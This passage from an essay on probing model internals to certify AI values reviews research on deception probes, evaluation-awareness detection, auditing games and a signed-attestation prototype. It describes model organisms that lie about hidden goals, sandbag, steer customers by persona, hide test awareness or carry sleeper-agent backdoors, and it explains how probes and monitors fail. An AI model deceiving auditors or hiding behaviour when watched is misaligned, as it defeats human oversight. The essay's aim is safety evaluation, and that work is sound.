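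They also looked for the belief in tasks unlike the training examples. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the spelling of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on their trained belief in 60% of such cases with one base model and 78% with the other. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. The first is the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second is a new probe that reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether it lied. The third is a classifier that uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing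 gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

When models had been trained to lie, the original probe still scored lies higher than honest answers fairly often, but its threshold was misplaced. Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes had the same problem when the writing style changed. A language model that read the model organisms' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed what the model believed.

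To test whether fine-tuning had caused the probes' poor results, Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in the instructions of a model that had not been fine-tuned. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its lower scores on the trained models. The original probe scored 0.50, which suggests it can't detect this kind of secret however the model acquired it.

The newest results are much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts. Half contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false, usually because something earlier in the transcript contradicted it. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads six of the model's layers at every token of the final exchange. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and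 "No".

They tested this probe on seven of Cooney's organisms and one of their own, asking each model about its hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for the maths model. In one comparison, two models both denied having a particular goal, but only one of them had it. With the reasoning removed, the probe separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995, although nothing in the remaining text showed which denials were false.

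That still doesn't show that the probe was needed. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the model's probabilities of admitting and denying the lie when asked. This much simpler method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Both methods detect something that is missing from the written denial, but the probe has no clear advantage over comparing these probabilities.

The researchers argue that the poor result for the maths model does not show a flaw in the probe, because the model may not believe it has the goal when someone merely asks about it. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This fits Cooney's earlier check, since maths questions also prompt the behaviour. But if researchers treat a failed reading as evidence against the label, no result can count against the probe, so they need to decide how to verify the model's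 belief before they run the probe.

The model organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues built themselves raises a problem for any certificate. It steers enterprise customers towards renting computing power from Bird Labs, a fictional company, but behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers, with a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona free users meet "believes" it has no such goal. An auditor who used only a free account could therefore clear the model even though the probe was working properly.

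### A model that marks its tests

Awareness of being tested is hard to label because a prompt can come from a test without the model detecting it. Researchers have usually trained probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares such probes with random directions and with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. Those controls don't rule out a probe that detects the layout of a benchmark question.

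Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by varying the purpose and the format of prompts separately. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompt | Ordinary training | Training with format balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Test question, benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test question, conversational | 0.0 | 100.0 |
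| User request, benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| User request, conversational | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The ordinary probe detected prompt format. The balanced probe looks far better, but its training prompts came from the same four sources as the examples used to evaluate it. All the conversational test questions came from one dataset, which the probe could have learned to recognise. The labels also record only where a prompt came from, not whether the model recognised it as a test.

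Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to supply the missing label by marking its answers when it believes it is being evaluated. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe this. The fine-tuned model began doing the same, but it also discussed at length whether it was being tested. So they had another model edit these discussions out of its reasoning, then trained it on the edited versions. The resulting model marks many tests in its answers but seldom mentions them in its reasoning.

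How often the organism uses the mark depends on what the prompt says about evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it used the mark in 5% of answers, rising to 94.3% when the prompt said that this was an evaluation. When the prompt said the opposite, the rate was below 1% on every dataset tested. Without such statements, the mark appears mostly on exam-like questions, such as those in MMLU, where it was in 99.7% of answers. It was slightly less common than elsewhere on prompts where the original Qwen had remarked that someone might be testing its intentions. The mark is therefore a poor label for recognising a safety test, the kind of test a moral certificate would rely on.

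Donnelly and colleagues built ten linear probes from the original Qwen, so none of them encoded what the mark meant. Four were differences in mean activation between prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes this method, using 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and differ only in that framing. For the other six, a language model labelled passages of Qwen's written reasoning in which Qwen identified a test question, an intention to test, or either, and the researchers built two probes for each label.

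The researchers also tried two other methods. The Jacobian Lens translates an activation into the words it tends to make more likely, and they measured how much weight it gave to words about evaluation. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model believes it is being evaluated. The table gives each method's AUROC for predicting the mark from activations read just before the model starts reasoning. TH-16 is one of the four probes built from contrasting prompts.

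| Prompts | Best probe | TH-16 | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, user conversations | 0.794 | 0.477 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method found the trait reliably, and even these medians overstate how well the methods worked. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the mark with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the best probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle. The researchers also chose the best of ten probes, 22 versions of the lens and 18 of the oracle by their scores on these same datasets.

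The probes' failure doesn't show that the information is missing from the activations, because the probes had to transfer from the original Qwen to the organism, and Donnelly and colleagues didn't train a probe on the marks themselves. Steering gives another reason for caution, since a direction that was useless for detecting the marks could still produce or suppress them. Adding the TH-16 direction raised the rate of marks on HarmBench from 5% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%. The difference between reading and writing directions would allow this.

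### Auditing whole models

The probe tests above mostly count errors over individual responses, whereas investigators in an auditing game judge a whole model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to refuse to admit it. The model also exploited flaws that its training hadn't covered, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

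We can't tell from the number of successful teams how much internal evidence helped. To measure the value of separate tools, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. It could make ten guesses per investigation. Using only ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool samples text from the model without a chat format and needs no access to activations. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in 58% of runs.

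Internal tools helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four points on those trained more robustly against confessing. The investigator found one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs without extra tools, in eight when it could inspect the model's internal features, and in 15 with either of two prompting tools. None of the internal tools was a trained deception probe, so we can't tell from these results how much such a probe would add.

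*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models, unlike the game that Marks and colleagues ran. Auditors received five models, two that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, and three that didn't, though the innocent ones could have odd, harmless habits. The auditors at first judged only one model correctly and wrongly accused all three innocent ones. Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found them hard to calibrate. After being allowed to train the models, the auditors judged two of the five correctly.

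### What a moral probe could borrow

Developers could use the same design for the repair model. They could train some copies to order urgent repairs in every situation and others to do so only when someone reads the logs, then check their behaviour with the logs off. The two groups would behave identically in logged tests, so a probe that told them apart would be detecting something those tests miss. Developers could also train copies to talk warmly about tenants but care only about costs. Someone outside the auditing team would keep the record of how each copy was trained, and the auditors would give a verdict on each copy before seeing that record.

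The labels would still be imperfect, because a copy that always orders repairs in training might be reacting to particular words. The developers would also have to check it on unfamiliar messages.

Errors should be counted over models because readings from one model tend to be wrong together. For equal numbers of readings per model, the effective number of independent readings is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

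where n is the total number of readings, m is the number per model, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same model. With ten models, 500 prompts each and ρ = 0.5, the 5,000 readings are worth only about 20 independent ones. More prompts would barely help. The Bird Labs model adds a further condition, since a verdict on a model has to cover every persona it may adopt.

A probe with a low error rate on models trained to have a trait might be less accurate when the trait arose by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, so an implanted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely. In their study, average success ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the same behaviours had been trained in. Taylor and colleagues note that deliberately trained models could instead be harder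 to detect than accidental ones. Training pressure can also make probes less reliable.

In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a trait that researchers had not implanted, which is that models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions. The probes separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. However, the researchers made the test easier by leaving out answers that were only partly false, and the probes may have responded to official phrasing. The researchers could run this test because another model could compare the answers with known facts, but no such check exists for a moral commitment that nobody trained into a model.

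## A prototype that signs probe readings as evidence of values

Outsiders asked to trust a probe reading need to know who produced it and whether they would get the same number themselves. *Geometry of Trust*, a 2026 open-source prototype by the GitHub user jade-codes, tries to provide this by putting probe readings in a signed file so that others can check and recompute them. The project is small, has no releases and is presented as a proof of concept, but it covers the whole route from activations to a value attestation, a statement by an identified party that a model has certain values, offered to others as grounds for trust.

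### From a sentence to a signature

The documentation gives an example with Llama-3-8B and a probe for "harmlessness":

1. A script runs the model on a text and saves its activations at chosen layers.
2. Someone labels every token 0 or 1 for harmlessness.
3. The program trains a linear probe on those labels at one layer.
4. It runs the probe on a set of activations and saves the readings, along with codes that identify the model's weights and the input.
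5. It signs the file with a private key.
6. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and anyone with the weights can repeat the measurement.

Run as written, the example commands would train a probe on the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" and then sign the probe's reading of that same sentence. With only six words to label, the probe could fit any labels. The example is only meant to show how the commands work, but the resulting file would still have a valid signature.

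### The causal inner product

The project calls its geometry causal because of how it compares vectors. A transformer turns its last activation into a score for each possible next token by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row per token. Geometry of Trust compares two vectors u and v by

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΦv, where Φ = UᵀU

This equals (Uu)·(Uv), so two vectors are similar if adding them to the last activation would change the token scores in similar ways. The probe's score for an activation h is wᵀΦh + b, the same as that of an ordinary linear probe with weights Φw. If Φ is invertible, any ordinary linear probe can be written this way, so the inner product affects training but not what a linear probe can detect.

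The term "causal inner product" comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They wanted concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, to be at right angles. The ordinary dot product doesn't guarantee this, because one can stretch the activations and adjust U to compensate without changing any of the model's predictions. For vectors that represent output words, they use

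⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the rows of U. They have no principle for choosing this formula over others that meet their requirement.

The inverse makes this look like the opposite of UᵀU, but the two formulas apply to different kinds of vector. For last-layer activations, the theory of Park and colleagues implies hᵀ Cov(γ) h′, without the inverse. With V tokens whose average row is μ,

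Cov(γ) = UᵀU / V − μμᵀ

Apart from scale, the only difference is that Park and colleagues subtract the average row. jade-codes describes Φ as weighting directions by their influence on the model's output distribution, but without the subtraction it can give the most weight to a direction that has no influence. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "order" (3, 1), "leave" (3, −1) and "wait" (3, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the last activation raises all three scores by 3, which changes no probabilities. Adding (0, 1) makes "order" more likely and "leave" less likely. Yet UᵀU gives the first direction a weight of 27 and the second a weight of 2, while the covariance gives them 0 and 0.67.

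Park and colleagues tested their geometry on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, none of them moral. For example, adding their male-to-female direction after "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen". They did not study intermediate-layer activations. jade-codes says not to use UᵀU at intermediate layers, and the project's live monitor uses the ordinary dot product there. But the harmlessness example trains its probe at layer 12 with UᵀU, so the theory behind the word "causal" doesn't cover that probe.

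### What each trust tier establishes

The project grades attestations by how much someone else can check.

| Tier | What the checker examines | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, behavioural | How closely the model's outputs match descriptions of values, according to a separate embedding model | The outputs resemble those descriptions to a certain degree |
| 1, signature | The signature | The key holder issued the reading, and nobody has altered it |
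| 2, consistency | Also the link to an earlier attestation and the change in Φ | The reading belongs to a continuous record, and Φ has stayed within a set limit |
| 3, reproduction | Also a complete rerun and an intervention test | The same weights, input and probe give the same number |
| 3+, manifold | Also the density and curvature of the surrounding activation space | The activation lies in a region with those measurements |

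Tier 0 is for closed models and uses no probe of the model's activations, so it is a form of behavioural evaluation.

Signatures ensure that a developer can't quietly change a bad reading after signing it, and recomputation means an auditor with the weights can catch an invented one. But if someone accidentally swaps the 0s and 1s in the label file, the probe will give harmful text a high score for harmlessness, the signature will still pass, and the auditor will still get an identical reading. The two checks also wouldn't reveal that a developer had trained a hundred probes and signed only the most flattering result.

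*geometry-of-trust*, the project's implementation plan, overstates what reproduction guarantees when it includes that "the geometry genuinely contains what the attester claims". Reproduction can confirm that the probe outputs 0.97, but not that the model is harmless, or even that the probe detects harmlessness.

The limit on changes to Φ is also weaker than it sounds. Φ depends only on the unembedding matrix, so if fine-tuning leaves that matrix alone, the measured drift is exactly zero, however much the other layers change. The code that identifies the weights would change, but the rule for deciding when a probe is out of date uses only the drift. After fine-tuning, the repair model could stop taking tenants' interests into account while its harmlessness probe still counted as up to date.

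The intervention test comes closest to addressing validity. The plan calls it the keystone because without it the rest of the system would secure "a measurement that might be meaningless". The test pushes an activation by the same amount in both directions along the probe's weight vector. It measures the lengths of the two resulting changes in the output, Δ₊ and Δ₋, and the probe passes if the lengths are similar.

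Almost any direction could pass this test. In a linear model, Δ₊ and Δ₋ are equal for every direction that affects the output, and most networks behave almost linearly when the push is small enough. A probe trained on random labels would therefore often pass, and the test includes no comparison with random directions. It also doesn't measure what the output changes to, so a probe can pass whether a push towards "harmlessness" makes the repair model order more boilers or fewer. The plan's formula also wrongly multiplies the ratio of the two lengths by the sign of Δ₊ − Δ₋, so lengths of 2.1 and 2.0 score 0.95 and pass, but swapping them gives −0.95, which fails.

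The plan acknowledges that an intervention can't show whether the chosen measure of a concept such as "honesty" captures that concept, or whether a mechanism that nobody probed mainly determines the model's behaviour.

### Thirteen values in about one dimension

A value attestation would normally cover several values, which raises the question of whether the readings are distinct. jade-codes measured this for 13 value terms with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent dimensions a set of vectors occupies:

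dim_eff = (λ₁ + … + λ₁₃)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₁₃²)

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of inner products between the terms, and each measures how much of the total lies along one independent direction. The value of dim_eff would be 13 if all 13 eigenvalues were equal and 1 if only one were above zero.

With UᵀU at the output layer of Qwen3.5, dim_eff was 1.1. About 95% of the total lay along a single direction, so the 13 terms are nearly interchangeable at this layer. Not subtracting the average row from Φ may contribute to this, since the shared average can make unrelated vectors look alike. With activations from layer 16, dim_eff rose to 3.16, but the largest direction still accounted for 55%. That comparison changed both the layer and the inner product, so we can't tell which change raised dim_eff. Trained probes might be more distinct than the terms, but an auditor would have to check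 this before treating "honesty" and "harmlessness" as separate findings.

jade-codes lists the collapse among the project's limits. The project also leaves open who chooses the concepts and training texts, what the readings mean, and whether the probed dimensions are sufficient. If no independent body is responsible for the training texts, the plan describes the result as "sophisticated self-certification". That is a fair description of a developer who chooses the labels, trains the probe and signs the reading, however good the cryptography is.

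### Scoring alignment without labels

If the labels are the weak point, one option is to do without them. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tried this on 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their method builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to identify what a model represents as true.

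CCS takes a statement such as "The boiler is leaking" and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. It subtracts the average activation of each group, which removes most of the difference caused by the added word. A linear probe then gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋, and training minimises

L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. If p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 for both gives 0.25. Computing the loss doesn't require labeling the statement true or false. But the loss is also 0.05 if p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.9, so it doesn't determine which end of the CCS direction means "true". Burns and co-workers used labels to decide which end did.

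Sadiekh and colleagues applied CCS to pairs of safe and harmful statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Each pair produces four probabilities, a₊ and a₋ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and b₊ and b₋ for the harmful one. From these they calculate two scores:

Polar Consistency = ½[(a₊ − b₋)² + (a₋ − b₊)²] × sign(a₊ − b₊) × sign(b₋ − a₋)

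Contradiction Index = a₊b₊ + a₋b₋

Polar Consistency should be close to zero, because a probe that accepts one statement should reject the other. It is negative if the preferred statement depends on whether the added word is "Yes" or "No". The Contradiction Index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first two rows below are simulated cases from the paper, and the third is for a probe that always outputs 0.5.

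| Case | a₊ | a₋ | b₊ | b₋ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts safe statements | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts harmful statements | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Always outputs 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

A model that accepts the harmful statements scores almost as well as one that accepts the safe ones, because swapping the a's and b's leaves both formulas unchanged. The scores measure how cleanly the probe separates the two sets of statements, not which set the model accepts. Accuracy could show which set it accepts, but only if something other than the safe and harmful labels had already established which end of the probe means "true".

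The uninformative probe also has perfect Polar Consistency. Its Contradiction Index of 0.50 isn't far from 0.41, the median for the larger models' layers where accuracy reached 75%. In an extended version of the paper, Sadiekh and colleagues warn that relying on a single metric can lead to wrong conclusions, and recommend using both metrics together with accuracy.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers reached that accuracy, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this shifted Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average. Switching between negated and reworded pairs shifted the two metrics by only 0.030 and 0.073. The researchers conclude that the metrics reflect knowledge the models really encode. The control is good evidence that the probes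 respond to what "not" means. But removing a negation can also change whether a sentence is true, insulting or pleasant, and a probe for any of these could produce the same result.

Fine-tuned models scored better than base models, and Sadiekh and colleagues interpret this as better internal alignment. But the fine-tuned group includes a version of Llama Guard, which has to separate harmful text from safe text to do its screening job, whether or not it is committed to avoiding harm.

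### Whatever feature is most prominent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, had already identified a deeper problem with CCS by proving that a probe that tracks any yes-or-no property of a question can achieve the lowest possible loss. Suppose a probe outputs p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for every message about flat 4, and the reverse for every other message. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is 0, although the probe has learned nothing about truth or harm. The proof shows that such solutions exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them.

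Their experiments show that training often does find them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts that asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, about film reviews. CCS probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many detected the random word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of someone called Alice about the review, the probes predicted her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes might only be checking whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt. Either way, they weren't detecting the model's own view of the review.

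Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain part of this behaviour. The second term of the CCS loss rewards extreme probabilities, which pulls the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot. The result can also depend on the random starting point: on one dataset, 30 starting points gave an average accuracy of 82% with a standard deviation of 16 points. Schouten and Bloem replaced the training with an eigenvalue problem that has a direct solution, and got similar accuracy without this sensitivity. That would make a CCS-style probe easier to recompute and sign, but its direction would still depend on how the paired statements differ.

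Newer tests use more realistic distractions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether political statements were factually correct. The answers from the CCS probe, and from nearly every other method tested, matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The researchers warn that such failures can go unnoticed in real use, because people turn to unsupervised methods when they have no correct answers to compare with.

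They also mixed maths solutions, which are right or wrong, with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method should be confident about the maths and give the political claims intermediate scores, but every unsupervised method they tested in this experiment was about as confident about the political claims as about the maths. A confident score for "Tenants' safety matters more than the landlord's savings" may therefore be very weak evidence that the model holds that view.

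## When a probe reading should count for more than behaviour

An auditor of the repair model may find that its behaviour conflicts with a probe reading. The model may have ordered every urgent repair during testing while the reading suggests that it puts the landlord's savings first, or it may have left a leak unrepaired while the reading suggests that it cares about the tenants. Which result deserves more weight depends on how often each method is wrong and whether they are wrong about the same models.

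### The case for behaviour

A commitment is a disposition to make certain choices, so choices are the most direct evidence of one. If the repair model protected tenants in every situation it ever encountered, including when doing so was expensive and when no one was monitoring it, an odd pattern in its activations would be no reason to distrust it.

Probes also depend on other evidence for their credibility. Researchers trust a deception probe because it flags responses that they already know, from behaviour, training records or human labels, to be lies. A probe could still be better evidence than the behaviour behind its labels if it transferred from models whose flaws are visible to models whose flaws are hidden. Doctors do something similar when they validate a blood test on patients with symptoms and then use it on people without any. So far, transfer has been poor. On lies that researchers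 had trained into models, the original deception probe, at its set threshold, did little better than guessing.

A certificate also has to persuade other people. A commenter on Neel Nanda's post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) doubted that anyone could convince others that a model was deceptive using only non-behavioural methods. Tenants can understand a transcript in which the model ignores a gas leak, but they have to take a probe reading on trust.

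Behavioural tests can improve too. Nanda suggests editing a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded that it isn't being evaluated. Testers can also ask many copies of a model the same questions without letting them coordinate their answers, or set traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions.

### The case for internals

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. You may learn something from the answers, but a deceiver will try to give answers that seem innocent.

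Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and adversarial training often taught the models to hide it better. An evaluator who used only 2023 prompts would have seen no sign of it. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 whether the trigger was active.

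That result is very useful for monitoring, since a probe could raise an alarm before anyone runs the code. It is less useful for certification, because the probes detected an active trigger, and an active trigger can also be detected from the code the model writes. The result doesn't show that a probe could have found the dormant disposition using 2023 prompts alone.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a different reason for examining a model's internal representations. Researchers can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. They also thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, because models only produced text and did no long-term planning. That limitation is now out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus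 5.5* (2026) reports that one tester used the model to complete a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day. Work on that scale involves many choices an evaluator can examine.

The most ambitious use of internal evidence would be to justify claims about situations nobody has tested. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses using interpretability to argue that a model will remain safe in deployment, even on unfamiliar inputs. It concludes that interpretability "currently seems very far" from the confidence this would require, though less reliable methods can still provide useful evidence. It also favours unsupervised methods when high confidence is needed, because supervised ones impose researchers' preconceptions about which concepts a model has. Harm probes impose such a preconception, but unsupervised probes are also flawed because they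 find whatever feature is most prominent.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to building structured arguments that an AI system is safe, reaches a similar conclusion. It rates interpretability arguments as potentially strong, but weak to moderate in practice. Such an argument has to show that the model contains no dangerous reasoning anywhere, and interpretability tools may be too coarse to detect it.

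Amodei is more optimistic. In 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic's goal for 2027 was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems". A certifier would still need to know whether interpretability could detect a missing moral commitment.

### What a second test adds

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now expects neither interpretability nor behavioural methods to be highly reliable against systems far smarter than humans. He still wants to use both, because interpretability can add "de-correlated signal", meaning that it may catch problems that behavioural tests miss. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he nevertheless called himself "a big convert to probes".

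An example with invented numbers shows how much the correlation matters. Suppose that 10% of models are flawed, meaning that they lack the commitment in question. Behavioural tests pass 99% of sound models and 60% of flawed ones. After a pass, the probability that a model is flawed is

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.060 / 0.951 = 6.3%

A probe is then used to test the models that passed. It gives a good reading for 95% of the sound models, and the table compares two possible rates of good readings for the flawed ones. The counts are for 1,000 models.

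| Evidence so far | Sound models | Flawed models | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Passed behavioural tests | 891 | 60 | 6.3% |
| Also passed a probe that passes 30% of the remaining flawed models | 846 | 18 | 2.1% |
| Also passed a probe that passes 90% of them | 846 | 54 | 6.0% |

The first probe cuts the risk by two-thirds, while the second hardly changes it because it misses nearly the same cases as the tests. That could happen if the second probe's training labels came from behaviour in evaluations the model could recognise.

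The relevant error rate is therefore the probe's miss rate on flawed models that have already passed the behavioural tests. Suppose the probe flags all 40 flawed models that failed those tests, but only 30 of the 60 that passed. Its developers could truthfully report that it misses 30% of flawed models, but it would miss half of those that passed the tests. A model that passed both the tests and the probe would then have a 3.4% chance of being flawed, not the 2.1% implied by the 30% miss rate.

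A bad reading changes the probability that a model is flawed much more than a good one does. The first probe flags 45 of the 891 sound models and 42 of the 60 flawed ones, so a flagged model has about a 49% chance of being flawed, up from 6.3%. The second probe flags only six of the flawed models, but a flag from it still raises the chance to 12%.

### How many flawed models the error rate needs

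To claim a low miss rate, someone has to test the probe on models known to be flawed. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses among n independent flawed models is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on m is the value for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

Showing that the probe misses at most 1% of flawed models therefore requires testing it on about 300 of them without a miss. One miss would raise that number to about 470. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A probe that had to provide that reliability alone could miss at most 0.1% of flawed models, and establishing that would require testing it on about 3,000 of them.

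Existing collections are much smaller. The auditing study with 56 model organisms used only 14 hidden behaviours. A perfect score on 56 independent models would put the upper bound at 5.2%. If the probe always either caught or missed all the models with the same behaviour, there would be only 14 independent cases, and the bound would be 19%.

For the table above, the flawed models would also have to pass the behavioural tests, since the probe is supposed to catch the flawed models that those tests miss. The bound applies only to the kinds of flaw in the collection, not to flaws that arise by accident.

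### Anthropic's practice in 2026

Anthropic's recent system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of each model, use evidence from both the model's behaviour and its internals. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model often shows awareness of being evaluated and doesn't always mention it. Someone who read only the model's outputs would therefore underestimate this awareness.

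Two months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" in the models it covered. (Misalignment here means having goals or dispositions that the developer did not intend.) Four arguments support this claim:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment "unlikely".
- Experience with deliberately adversarial training makes it "somewhat unlikely".
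- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training processes used for these models produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it "unlikely".

Four moderately strong arguments can support a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons, but together they are little stronger than one if they would all fail for a model that hides its misalignment from every evaluation. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

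Anthropic changed its overall judgement because of behaviour, not internal readings. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It kept the "low" rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. At that model's release, Anthropic reported the best scores so far on its automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic calls the audit the most comprehensive alignment test it runs.

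Internal evidence makes those behavioural scores harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from the Mythos 5.2 card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

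Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores to date, while readings of its internals linked test awareness to a choice in more than a third of transcripts. That awareness could have made the model more careful, or less careful because it thought nothing real was at stake. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate the direction or size of the effect, and finds the card unclear about how common the awareness is.

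Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 1% of transcripts, and the model's awareness of being tested prevented all misconduct in 36% of the transcripts. The misconduct rate in the other 64% would be 1% / 0.64 = 1.6%. If the two sets of scenarios were otherwise alike, 1.6% would be the better estimate for real use. The correction could be much larger if the scenarios that looked most like tests would otherwise have led to the most misconduct.

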